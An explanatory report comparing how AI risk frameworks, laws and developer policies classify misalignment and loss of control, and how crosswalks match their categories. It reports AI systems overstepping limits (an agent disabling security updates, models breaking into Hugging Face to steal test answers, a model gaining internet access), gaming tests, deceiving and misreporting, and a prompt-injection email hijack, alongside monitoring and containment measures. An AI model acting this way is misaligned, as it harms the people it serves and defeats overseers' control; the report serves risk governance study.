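| Case | OWASP | Six agencies | Google | Microsoft's 2026 additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent disables updates to increase uptime | Tool misuse, possibly rogue agent | Behaviour: goal misalignment | Rogue action | No match |
| Agent deletes logs for an insider | Identity and privilege abuse | Behaviour, or privilege | Unclear whose intent counts | Possibly goal hijacking |
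| Hidden email instruction makes agent send out documents | Goal hijack | Behaviour: malicious exploitation | Rogue action and data disclosure | Goal hijacking |

The schemes have an obvious category for the email attack. They differ most on how to classify the uptime agent, the only one of the three cases in which nobody intended harm.

### Does loss of control need its own category?

The six agencies recommend handling AI security within established cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. Their main reason is that AI systems are IT systems: they run on ordinary hardware and software, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. Companies already know how to limit access, monitor systems, respond to incidents and layer defences, and these methods also work on agents.

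The firewall case supports them, because a security team that finds its logs missing has to contain the damage before it knows whether the cause was an insider, a misunderstanding or a misaligned agent. If each cause belonged to a different department, the departments might spend the first hour deciding which of them should respond. A new AI safety team would also need the access, tools and round-the-clock staff that the security team already has.

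The agencies acknowledge that existing frameworks may not be enough, because security tools for agents have gaps and rules designed for people don't always work for autonomous systems. They also recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards in the interactions between components as well as in individual faults. It can cover both safety and security, so a company could use it within its security programme to find failures that involve no attacker.

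The opposing worry is that security staff will miss such failures because they are looking for intruders and broken rules. Snyk illustrates this with a fictional agent called Indexer, which maintains a company's search index. After reading a misleading document, Indexer starts to treat popularity as a measure of relevance. Security advisories are rarely popular, so they gradually disappear from search results. Investigators find no malicious code or policy violation, because Indexer had permission for each action.

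Snyk calls the document poisoned, so the story is only partly about behaviour without an attacker. But an agent could learn the same mistaken measure from a careless instruction, and the error would be just as hard to notice. Snyk recommends writing down what each agent should be doing, in a form that software can enforce, as well as what it may access. It concedes that most teams have never written such a specification for any system.

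In *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, Cisco, which also sells security products, describes these failures as a separate objective in its updated framework, called "Agent Autonomy Failures". It warns that they may not trigger the guardrails that check for harmful content. Cisco has also written detailed rules for telling neighbouring categories apart. Berkeley's profile for AI agents also has a loss-of-control category. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists warning signs that an ordinary security dashboard may not show, such as concealing errors to avoid correction or pursuing a goal that worked in training but causes harm in a new situation.

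Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports on an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. He wasn't trying to attack anyone, but the request led to what Axios calls the country's first known autonomous AI hack.

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found an autonomous agent inside its infrastructure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that Hugging Face and OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, interprets the intrusion as specification gaming, because the models were trying to solve a test and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers.

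Both sides can use this incident. For Hugging Face, the immediate problem was the same as in any other intrusion. The company detected and contained the agent, relying substantially on its own AI-based defences, and could do so without knowing the agent's goal. This is what the agencies would hope for. At OpenAI, however, the danger came from the company's own models during a test. A risk assessment that started with a list of possible attackers could easily have missed it. The Institute for Security and Technology treats the incident as a warning sign of loss of control. In exercises it ran in 2025, it had found that monitoring and response lagged well behind the models' capabilities.

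The two positions are largely compatible. The agencies object to a separate discipline but not to a separate category, and their guidance has a heading for goal misalignment. Cisco has a category for autonomy failures within a framework that covers both security and safety. A company could leave the security team in charge of its agents and still put failures that involve no attacker in a separate category, with its own tests. This would take little extra work, and without it the team may never test how an agent behaves when nobody is attacking it.

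This arrangement works less well for gradual loss of control. If a company's staff slowly forget how to run its servers without the agent, there is no intrusion or unusual behaviour to investigate, and the agent may be working perfectly. A security team can revoke the agent's permissions in seconds, but someone else has to make sure the staff could then run the servers themselves.

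## How do AI developers and legislators classify these risks?

Legislators and AI developers mostly treat loss of control as an outcome to prevent and misalignment as one of its causes. They disagree about how severe that outcome must be to count. They also disagree about whether a company must act once a model can cause it, once the model starts to behave as though it might, or only after someone gets hurt.

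### The EU code's list of outcomes and list of sources

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* names four systemic risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Appendix 1.4 describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This includes cases where people could easily regain control, which the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* excludes. The other three risks mostly involve people using a model to harm others.

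Misalignment isn't on that list. It appears in Appendix 1.3, among the things that can give rise to a systemic risk, which fall into three groups:

- **Capabilities** are what a model can do, such as evading human oversight or copying itself.
- **Propensities** are what it tends to do. They include misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, and harmful resistance to having its goals changed.
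- **Affordances** and other circumstances are what the model's surroundings allow, such as access to tools and how closely people supervise it.

The uptime agent needed all three. It was able to change the server's settings, favoured uptime over security, and had permission to turn off the updates.

Each group also needs a different kind of evidence. Testers can measure a capability by prompting the model to perform as well as it can. They measure a propensity by observing what the model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave, preferably in a test it does not detect. An affordance is often the easiest to check, because an engineer can look up the model's permissions.

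Misalignment can contribute to risks other than loss of control. For example, a model that disregards fundamental rights could treat millions of people unfairly while remaining under its developer's control. The code requires companies to look for risks of this kind too, but they decide whether each one is systemic, whereas they must always treat loss of control as systemic.

Before a company puts a model on the market, it must write scenarios in which people lose control of the model. It then gathers outside information such as research and past incidents, tests the model, works out how the harm could happen, and estimates the risk. If the company finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It reports these steps to the EU's AI Office, and after release it keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents.

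The code fixes the category of risk, but each company sets its own criteria for what is acceptable, including the "tiers" that mark increasing levels of risk. This is understandable while nobody knows how to measure the risk well, but it allows two companies to assess similar models and reach opposite conclusions. The AI Office can at least compare the frameworks, since each company must send it an unredacted copy. Companies must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far.

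The code also treats one kind of escape as a security risk. Its definition of "insider threats" (Samwald et al.) includes a model that steals its own weights, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. A developer's security team therefore has to guard against the model as well as people.

The chapter's duties apply to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, not to businesses that only run an agent on their servers. However, model providers should take into account the software that others will foreseeably build around their models.

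### Two American definitions

California's Senate Bill 53 treats loss of control much more narrowly. Developers of the most advanced models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and loss of control counts as one if it causes death or bodily injury. The law doesn't define loss of control any further, so whether an incident qualifies depends mainly on whether someone was hurt or killed. An AI that deletes a company's database or escapes onto the internet without injuring anyone hasn't caused a reportable loss of control, although the escape could be reportable for another reason.

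Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their safeguards or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. This applies even if nobody has been injured. The provision is the closest the law comes to naming misalignment, and the behaviour it describes closely resembles what researchers call scheming.

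The law also requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which include a model evading the control of its developer or user. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a company can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give a company's own categories some legal force, but they may also encourage vague wording, because vague commitments are harder to violate.

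The broadest definition of loss of control is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would create a programme at the Department of Energy to test the most advanced AI systems, partly for the likelihood of "loss-of-control scenarios". These include an AI subverting oversight or shutdown, but also an AI departing from the rules its operators have set.

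Suppose a company uses an AI assistant, built on one of these advanced models, to send invoices, and has a rule against sending them at the weekend. Someone sets the server to the wrong time zone, so a few customers get their invoices on Sunday evening. On Monday an employee corrects the setting.

The assistant broke its operators' rule, so on a literal reading of the bill this was a loss-of-control scenario. It wouldn't be a reportable loss of control in California, because the Sunday invoice injured nobody. It wouldn't normally count under the EU code either, because people could redirect the assistant or switch it off throughout, and it didn't affect the EU market. It is hardly even misalignment, since the assistant was pursuing the right goal but using the wrong clock.

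A broad definition causes fewer problems in a testing programme than in a reporting law. Testers may want to record every broken rule in case small failures predict large ones. But if they published a single rate for all loss-of-control scenarios, readers couldn't tell whether it reflected stray invoices or models sabotaging their own shutdown.

### OpenAI's tiers

Developers have to turn these categories into something they can test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy both the EU code and the Californian law, uses the code's four categories. Its definition of loss of control takes the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model from the EU code and the rest from the Californian law, including autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

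That definition names an outcome, but the three tiers that OpenAI uses to assess the risk are almost entirely about capabilities:

- **Tier 1:** The model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts. It deceives people only in narrow situations that strongly prompt it to.
- **Tier 2:** The model roughly matches an expert on long tasks. It can reliably evade many kinds of test, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.
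- **Tier 3:** The model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can work alone for long periods. It is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out that it is evading human control.

OpenAI, like the EU code, lists misalignment as a possible source of risk. Its list is shorter than the code's and leaves out power-seeking and resistance to goal modification, but it mentions self-improvement twice.

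Capabilities are a reasonable early warning, since a model that can't evade even basic monitoring will struggle to escape, whatever its goals are. But they are a poor guide to how a model will behave. The uptime agent could have done its damage at Tier 1, and two models in Tier 3 could differ greatly in how readily they deceive people.

Another problem with Tier 3 is that a model belongs there partly because the tests have stopped working. OpenAI's answer is to treat test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. But this caution depends on someone at the company having doubts, and a model that hid its abilities well enough might not raise any.

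OpenAI considers the tier a model reaches together with the safeguards in place, so reaching a tier doesn't automatically stop a release. It doesn't deploy a model if the residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. OpenAI describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except for the parts about AI improving itself.

OpenAI's older policy, the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, has firmer triggers. The company can't release a model that reaches the High threshold in a category until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the Critical threshold, it also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group reviews the evidence, assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can reject.

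The thresholds in that policy cover only capabilities, in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. By August 2026, OpenAI thought it needed an approach that went beyond the policy. It wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Its reasons were the intrusion at Hugging Face and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

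### Anthropic's sabotage category

Anthropic used to connect capability and tendency in a single rule. Once a model crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, meaning roughly that it could do the work of a junior researcher at the company, Anthropic had to identify the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and explain in writing how it had reduced them. The rule made sense because a model that does much of a company's research has more opportunities to interfere with that research. Anthropic didn't have to do this for models below the threshold, even though they could also have misaligned goals.

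Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by July. According to Anthropic, the rewrite introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all its deployed models. Because the reports cover every deployed model, the company no longer has to wait for a model to cross a threshold before examining the risk from misalignment.

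Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers misalignment under the heading "Sabotage". Anthropic takes this to mean an AI using its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions. Sabotage is an event, so, as with Google's rogue actions, a company can look for it without first determining the AI's goals.

However, the evidence in that part of the report is largely about tendency. Anthropic considers its experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and how difficult it is to produce coherently or subtly misaligned models for research. It also considers tests of its current models, and concludes that they have no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals but do show some misalignment in particular contexts. The uptime agent could easily be an example of this context-specific misalignment, since it had no larger plan and behaved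 badly only when security conflicted with its instructions.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, welcomes the added transparency from the reports and roadmaps, but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's self-reporting. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers that a company be honest about its constraints than make a commitment it wouldn't keep. That is a fair point, although outsiders can easily notice a broken commitment.

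### Google DeepMind and NAVER

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a section on misalignment, but its thresholds are for a capability, instrumental reasoning, rather than for a tendency to be misaligned. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that without extra safeguards the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The company proposes to respond by automatically monitoring the model's reasoning. At the next level, monitoring may no longer be enough, and Google DeepMind leaves the solution to further research.

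A perfectly well-behaved model could reach either level. This is acceptable for a safety threshold, because the company would rather add a safeguard too early than too late. But the label could mislead someone who copied it into a list of risks, because "Misalignment: level 1 reached" suggests bad behaviour when the model may only have become more capable.

The 2024 framework from NAVER, a South Korean internet company, is much simpler. It has two categories, misuse and loss of control, and defines loss of control as the severe disempowerment of humanity. The uptime agent and the deleted database are far less severe than this, and even an AI that locked hospital administrators out of their systems for a week would probably not meet the definition. None of these cases is misuse either, so the framework leaves out most of the misalignment that a company is likely to encounter.

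NAVER re-evaluates its most advanced systems for loss of control every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. Neither trigger requires it to stop work on a system. Regular checks are useful because they don't depend on anyone noticing a problem, but a sixfold increase in performance is a poor measure of how close a system is to disempowering humanity.

The four companies' schemes compare as follows:

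| Developer | Category | What the name describes | What the company mainly assesses | What prompts action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Loss of control | Outcome | Capabilities | Residual risk above an "acceptable" level |
| Anthropic | Sabotage | Event | Tendencies, as well as capabilities | Risk reports on all deployed models; formerly a capability threshold |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Misalignment | Tendency | Capability for instrumental reasoning | Ability to undermine human control without extra safeguards |
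| NAVER (2024) | Loss of control | Extreme outcome | General performance | Three months passing, or a sixfold increase in performance |

### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Scores ranged from 8% of the maximum for Cohere's framework to 34% for Anthropic's, with a median of 18%.

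The median score for risk identification was 16%. Most companies listed familiar dangers, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody had listed yet. This matters for misalignment because a model may go wrong in a way the company's scenarios don't cover. The EU code requires a broader search, so companies that sign it will have to improve.

A framework that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would score 47% on risk identification and 54% overall. Companies could therefore close some of the gap by adopting practices their competitors already use. Copying would help less with loss of control. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' safeguards against it were "vastly underdeveloped", and that the frameworks usually described open research directions instead.

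Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Frameworks tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. OpenAI's rule about "acceptable" residual risk has the same weakness, so an outsider who knew all of a model's test results still couldn't predict whether OpenAI would release it.

These scores rate documents, and a company might do much more or much less than it promises in its framework. Stelling and colleagues mostly checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. Their criteria also come from an earlier proposal by some of the same people, so a company with a different idea of good risk management would score lower. Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it manages a third of its risks, and the score is out of date because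 Anthropic rewrote its policy two months later.

### One Astra released, the next withheld

OpenAI faced two decisions in September 2026 that show how much the type of risk can matter. The first concerned GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it was the first model OpenAI had designated as reaching the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which means it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the model for more safety testing, then released it but restricted its most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

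OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in particular better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October, but on 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other of how it reported its actions.

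OpenAI released a model that had reached the company's highest capability threshold but withheld the next one because of how it tended to behave. The two decisions are consistent because the risks differ. If the danger is that criminals will use a model's hacking skills, the company can restrict who gets them. Vetting customers wouldn't help much if the model tends to exceed its instructions, because the danger then comes with every ordinary request. An honest customer who asks for more uptime, for example, may end up without security updates.

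OpenAI's published thresholds don't explain the decision very well. None of the loss-of-control tiers is defined by how often a model exceeds its scope or misreports its work. The general rule about residual risk could cover both, but it sets no numerical limit. The EU code applies more specifically to the result, because a known worsening in a model's propensities can prevent it from counting as "similarly safe" to an earlier model, a status that can exempt a company from some outside testing.

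Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* supported the decision but wanted to know more about it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford pointed out that OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. He took this to mean that asking an AI to achieve a goal doesn't give it permission to do anything that might help. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem.

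Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, agreed with withholding the model, but observed that the published information didn't show how likely it was to cause harm. Knowing that a model is better or worse than its predecessor isn't enough to tell whether it is safe to release, because that also depends on how safe the predecessor was. A worse result is still a useful warning, since a company can notice that deception has increased even if it can't say exactly how much is acceptable.

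### The September training pause

OpenAI had already paused other work while it was deciding about GPT-6.1 Astra. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

The EU code classes internet access as an affordance. The model could reach something its developers hadn't meant it to reach. This doesn't show that the model was misaligned, because an AI can get online by searching for a way out or because an engineer has left one open. It also doesn't show loss of control in the stricter senses, since OpenAI was able to stop the work. In California, limited internet access wouldn't by itself be a reportable loss of control, because the law covers only loss of control that causes death or injury.

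The code's term "near miss" may fit best. Samwald and colleagues define it as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. With this term, people can take an event seriously without exaggerating it. Companies that sign the code must consider near misses when they list their risks, and a near miss that suggests an unacceptable risk is a reason to reassess the whole framework.

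OpenAI's response to a recent series of incidents would help whatever caused them. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that the company made this decision after the incidents. OpenAI also says that its strongest models now continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

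OpenAI had already tightened its monitoring in August. Under the system it described then, automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more thorough investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, even if they haven't confirmed a breach. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

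The pause also exposed a problem with thresholds that apply only when a company releases a model. They would not have covered the research model, which had no customers. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it confirmed that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI acknowledges that AI developers will find it hard to be as rigorous.

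By November, OpenAI was organising its safeguards by stage of development and release. During research, it focuses on containing models in isolated environments. When its own staff start using a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. At public release, when people outside the company can also use the model, it adds misuse to misalignment as a main category.

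## How are categories in different frameworks matched?

A company may have to answer to an EU regulator, a customer who uses NIST's framework and a security reviewer who works from OWASP's list. Each could use a different category for the uptime agent, which switched off security updates to avoid reboots. If the company assesses the agent separately for each of them, it repeats most of the work and may end up with three conflicting ratings. A crosswalk, a table that matches one framework's categories to another's, lets the company assess the risk once and reuse the results.

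Some publishers make crosswalks themselves. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists several between its AI guidance and documents from ISO, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. The work with Japan produced a crosswalk of terminology in April 2024 and one of concepts that September. OWASP's guide to scoring the risks of AI agents has an appendix that maps those risks to another OWASP list, its top ten.

### How IBM records links between risks

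IBM has built open-source software for this, called Risk Atlas Nexus or, more recently, AI Atlas Nexus. Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Atlas Nexus*, describe a version with nine risk taxonomies, including IBM's, NIST's and MIT's. Adding another takes five steps, which IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* and IBM's *Contributing a taxonomy or CoT templates* explain:

1. Store the taxonomy as structured data, in which every risk has an identifier, a name and a description.
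2. Propose links to risks in other taxonomies. A person can do this by hand, or the software can suggest links.
3. Record each link as a row in a file that follows the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM). A row names the two risks, the type of link and how someone arrived at it. It can also include an author, a date and a comment.
4. Have a person check the links.
5. Convert the file and load it into a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relationships between them.

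The software can suggest links by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, or by asking a language model whether two risks might be related. Some automation is attractive because the number of pairs grows quickly. IBM's atlas had 67 risks when IBM wrote its sample code, so comparing each one with all 24 of MIT's subdomains would mean checking 1,608 pairs.

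But similar wording can be misleading. OWASP and the six security agencies both have an entry for "rogue agents", though the agencies use the term more narrowly. IBM calls its automatic matching method experimental and says human verification is essential.

Once the links are in place, a user can describe a planned use of AI and have a language model pick out the likely risks from one taxonomy. The user reviews these, and the software shows the linked risks in other taxonomies, along with safeguards and tests. Without a link, the user may not see a useful safeguard. Bagehorn and colleagues included NIST's recommended actions in the software, but NIST's profile for generative AI has no category for misalignment. A company starting from IBM's "misaligned actions" will find NIST's advice on deactivating a system only if someone has linked that risk to one of NIST's categories, such as information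 security.

Some links seem to be missing. In November 2025, IBM's records held 556 risks from all its taxonomies and listed the IBM risks related to two of MIT's causal categories, "AI" and "post-deployment". The risk "misaligned actions" was in neither list, although deployed AI agents cause such actions. IBM had described the risk six months earlier, so probably nobody had gone back to add the links. A blank in a crosswalk can mean that two categories have nothing in common or that nobody has compared them.

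### What each type of link allows

The link types come from SKOS, a web standard for organising vocabularies. IBM's published records contain an example of each:

| Type | Published example | What a company can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | IBM's "Impact on the environment" and NIST's "Environmental Impacts" | The whole assessment |
| Close | IBM's "Toxic output" and NIST's "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content" | Most of the assessment, after checking the differences |
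| Broad (the second category is broader) | IBM's "Evasion attack" and NIST's "Information Security" | A problem, but not an all-clear |
| Narrow (the second category is narrower) | NIST's "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content" and IBM's "Harmful code generation" | An all-clear, if the tests covered the narrower risk |
| Related | IBM's "Toxic output" and "Violent Crimes" in AILuminate, a safety benchmark | Nothing directly, but it is a reason to look |

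The broad and narrow types are easy to misuse. For example, in an evasion attack, someone slightly alters a model's input so that the model gives a wrong result. A company whose model fails a test for this has an information security problem, but a company whose model passes may still have many others.

Chains of links can also mislead. If A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, then A should exactly match C. SKOS is designed not to apply this rule to close matches, because small differences add up from one link to the next.

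IBM's records show how quickly this can happen. NIST's category for obscene content, which includes intimate images shared without consent, is a close match to IBM's toxic output. Toxic output is also a close match to NIST's category for dangerous, violent or hateful content, which is a close match to "Dangerous or violent content" in a framework from Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Credo AI's category covers incitement to violence and instructions for committing crimes.

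Each link is defensible because the two categories it connects have something in common. But someone who followed all three links would use a test for fake nude images as evidence about instructions for making a bomb. NIST keeps its two categories separate, and IBM's record for obscene content has no direct link to Credo AI's category.

The records also list some pairs of categories twice, with a different type of match each time. For instance, they list NIST's dangerous content category and Credo AI's once as "close" and once as "related". A company needs to know which is correct, because it could reuse most of an assessment if the match is close but not if it is only related.

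### Linking "misaligned actions" to four frameworks

The table below links IBM's broad category of "misaligned actions" to four others. These four links are judgements based on comparing the definitions, whereas the examples above come from published crosswalks.

| Linked category | Type | Reason | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT 7.1: AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Close | Both cover AI acting against what people want or value | IBM's unsuitable uses of an agent; MIT's AI that evades human control |
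| OWASP ASI10: rogue agents | Related | A misaligned agent can become a rogue one | Agents that an attacker has compromised; milder misalignment |
| Six agencies: goal misalignment and unintended behaviour | Close | Both cover agents that pursue an objective in an unwanted way | Deception, which the agencies list separately |
| EU code: loss of control | Related | Misaligned actions can lead to loss of control | Which is the cause and which is the outcome |

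Someone else could reasonably match these categories differently. TechRepublic's summary of ASI10 includes misaligned agents, which might justify a stronger link. The agencies' heading could be a narrow match, because IBM's definition is broad enough to cover most of what the agencies describe.

The link between misaligned actions and loss of control in the EU code loses the most information. The label "related" shows that the two categories are connected, but not that one can cause the other. A better link would be a close match between misaligned actions and misalignment with human values, which the code lists among the sources of risk. Loss of control would still need to be assessed separately.

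Suppose the company tests the uptime agent and finds that it sacrifices security whenever doing so increases uptime. The company can use this result under IBM's, MIT's and the agencies' headings. For OWASP, it should also test whether an attacker could turn the agent against the company. If the company also developed the underlying model and had signed the EU code, it would need evidence that people can still direct, modify and shut down the model.

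The match also depends on which framework a company starts from. MIT's subdomain includes AI that evades human control, so it is closer to the EU's risk than IBM's category is. A company that matches MIT's subdomain to IBM's category, and then IBM's category to the EU code, would miss that similarity.

### The Eticas crosswalk

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* links Eticas's categories to 18 frameworks, in three tiers:

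- **Compliance:** the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001, the Council of Europe's AI convention, AIUC-1 (a certification standard for AI agents), and three IEEE standards on transparency, privacy and bias.
- **Reference:** NIST's AI framework and its generative AI profile, the OECD's AI principles, China's AI safety governance framework, an IEEE guide to explainable AI, OWASP's top ten for agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance's profile for agents.
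- **Academic:** MIT's repository, IBM's atlas, a privacy vocabulary from the web standards body W3C, and AIR 2024, a list of 314 risks drawn from government and company policies.

The tiers help readers judge how much a link matters. A link to the EU AI Act may explain why a company has to run a test, while a link to MIT's repository mainly helps the company compare its findings with research.

Eticas marks a category as strongly covered by a framework if at least one of the category's subcategories has an exact or close match in it. Twelve of the 18 frameworks strongly cover bias. Five strongly cover agentic AI: AIUC-1, the Cloud Security Alliance's profile, OWASP's list, IBM's atlas and AIR 2024. The EU AI Act and NIST's AI framework have only weaker matches for agentic AI, and the other 11 have none.

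Eticas concludes that only the frameworks written for agents, together with IBM's atlas, cover agentic risk directly. It attributes this to timing, since laws and standards take years to negotiate and agents came into wide use in about eighteen months. This explanation is convincing for the laws and the older standards. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't guarantee that a company has dealt with the risks of its agents, and Eticas recommends also using one of the frameworks written for agents.

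This conclusion is slightly too strong. AIR 2024 dates from 2024 and isn't specifically about agents, but it has a strong match in Eticas's own table. The table also shows no match between Agentic AI and MIT's repository, but both have a category for risks that involve several agents, so the table seems to be missing a link.

A framework can also be marked as strongly covering agentic AI without covering misalignment, because one close match is enough. An entry for IBM's agentic risks in an earlier Eticas data file mentions explainability, robustness and computational inefficiency, but not value alignment, where IBM puts misaligned actions. The same file combines OWASP's goal hijack, tool misuse and identity abuse into one entry, so a link to it doesn't show which of the three is relevant.

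The coverage table is even less help with loss of control, because it leaves out Eticas's unpublished category for the relationship between people and AI.

A coverage table only has rows for the categories a taxonomy already contains, so it can't show what the taxonomy lacks. Eticas therefore also checked its taxonomy against the twelve risks in NIST's generative AI profile. It found direct coverage of seven, partial coverage of four and a gap for intellectual property, which it reports because it prefers "named gaps over weak matches". But NIST's twelve risks don't include misalignment or loss of control, so this check couldn't have found a gap in either.

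Eticas doesn't always follow its own policy of not treating a harm as strictly equivalent to a safeguard, a policy it adopts because the two are different kinds of thing. Its main example treats the leaking of personal data as an exact match to an AIUC-1 safeguard for preventing such leaks, even though a company could have the safeguard and still leak data.

### One safeguard for many risks

Companies can also match frameworks through their safeguards. In *The Unified Control Framework*, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) describe doing this at Credo AI. They sorted 50 risk scenarios into 15 types, drawing mainly on the work of MIT, NIST and IBM. They then wrote more than 100 safeguards, at least one for each risk, and merged those that overlapped until they had 41. Each safeguard addresses between one and eight scenarios, and the average is 4.1. Red-team testing is one of those that address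 eight.

Safeguards that reduce risks are also linked to legal requirements. For example, a company may need to document its AI system to comply with the EU AI Act and Colorado's AI law, and the documentation also reduces the risk that users rely on the system for things it can't do. The company can write the documentation once, as long as it includes the details each law requires.

A link from a safeguard to a risk means only that the safeguard generally helps to a non-negligible degree, while a link to a law has to be more precise. For instance, New York City's law on automated hiring tools is linked to a general safeguard for fairness testing, but a company must also calculate a specific measure of disparate impact to comply.

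Eisenberg and colleagues took their misalignment scenario from MIT's subdomain 7.1 and kept the subdomain's name, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". This link is published, unlike those in the table of misaligned actions. The best-fitting safeguard is an "AI alignment validation system", which includes testing whether an AI keeps its goals, monitoring for drift and looking for deception. Gradual loss of control is closest to a separate scenario about the loss of human agency, and another safeguard covers human oversight and the ability to override the AI.

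Checking the uptime agent's decisions against the company's standards might have caught the problem, but monitoring for drift wouldn't have, because the agent's objective never changed. Restricting the agent's access would have been simpler, but the framework lists that as a separate safeguard, so a company that adopted only the safeguard with "alignment" in its name could miss it.

Eisenberg and colleagues tested the framework by matching it to Colorado's AI law. They report that their safeguards covered 13 of 14 requirements, although they list only 12. The exception was a duty to disclose algorithmic discrimination once a company discovers it. They therefore added a general incident-response process, bringing the total to 42 safeguards.

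This is a reasonable test of whether the framework can handle a new law, but a poor test of how it handles misalignment, because the listed requirements mostly concern discrimination, documentation and telling consumers about AI. The other main check was interviews with six or seven people, mostly colleagues. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how much the safeguards reduce any risk and that nobody has independently assessed whether companies using the framework comply with the law.

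### Do different mappers agree?

There is little evidence on whether two people would choose the same links. Eticas's auditors review their links by hand and treat them as tentative, but *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* doesn't report how often they agree. Eisenberg and colleagues had experts review their links but don't report an agreement rate either.

Eticas and IBM differ on how closely environmental harm categories match, although this should be one of the easiest risks to match and Eticas considers it the clearest case of agreement between frameworks. In its earlier data file, Eticas treats its own category as an exact match to both IBM's and MIT's, which implies that IBM's and MIT's categories exactly match each other. IBM lists those two only as related. IBM may have been more cautious with its links to MIT, but a company would reach different conclusions about what it could reuse depending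 on which file it downloaded.

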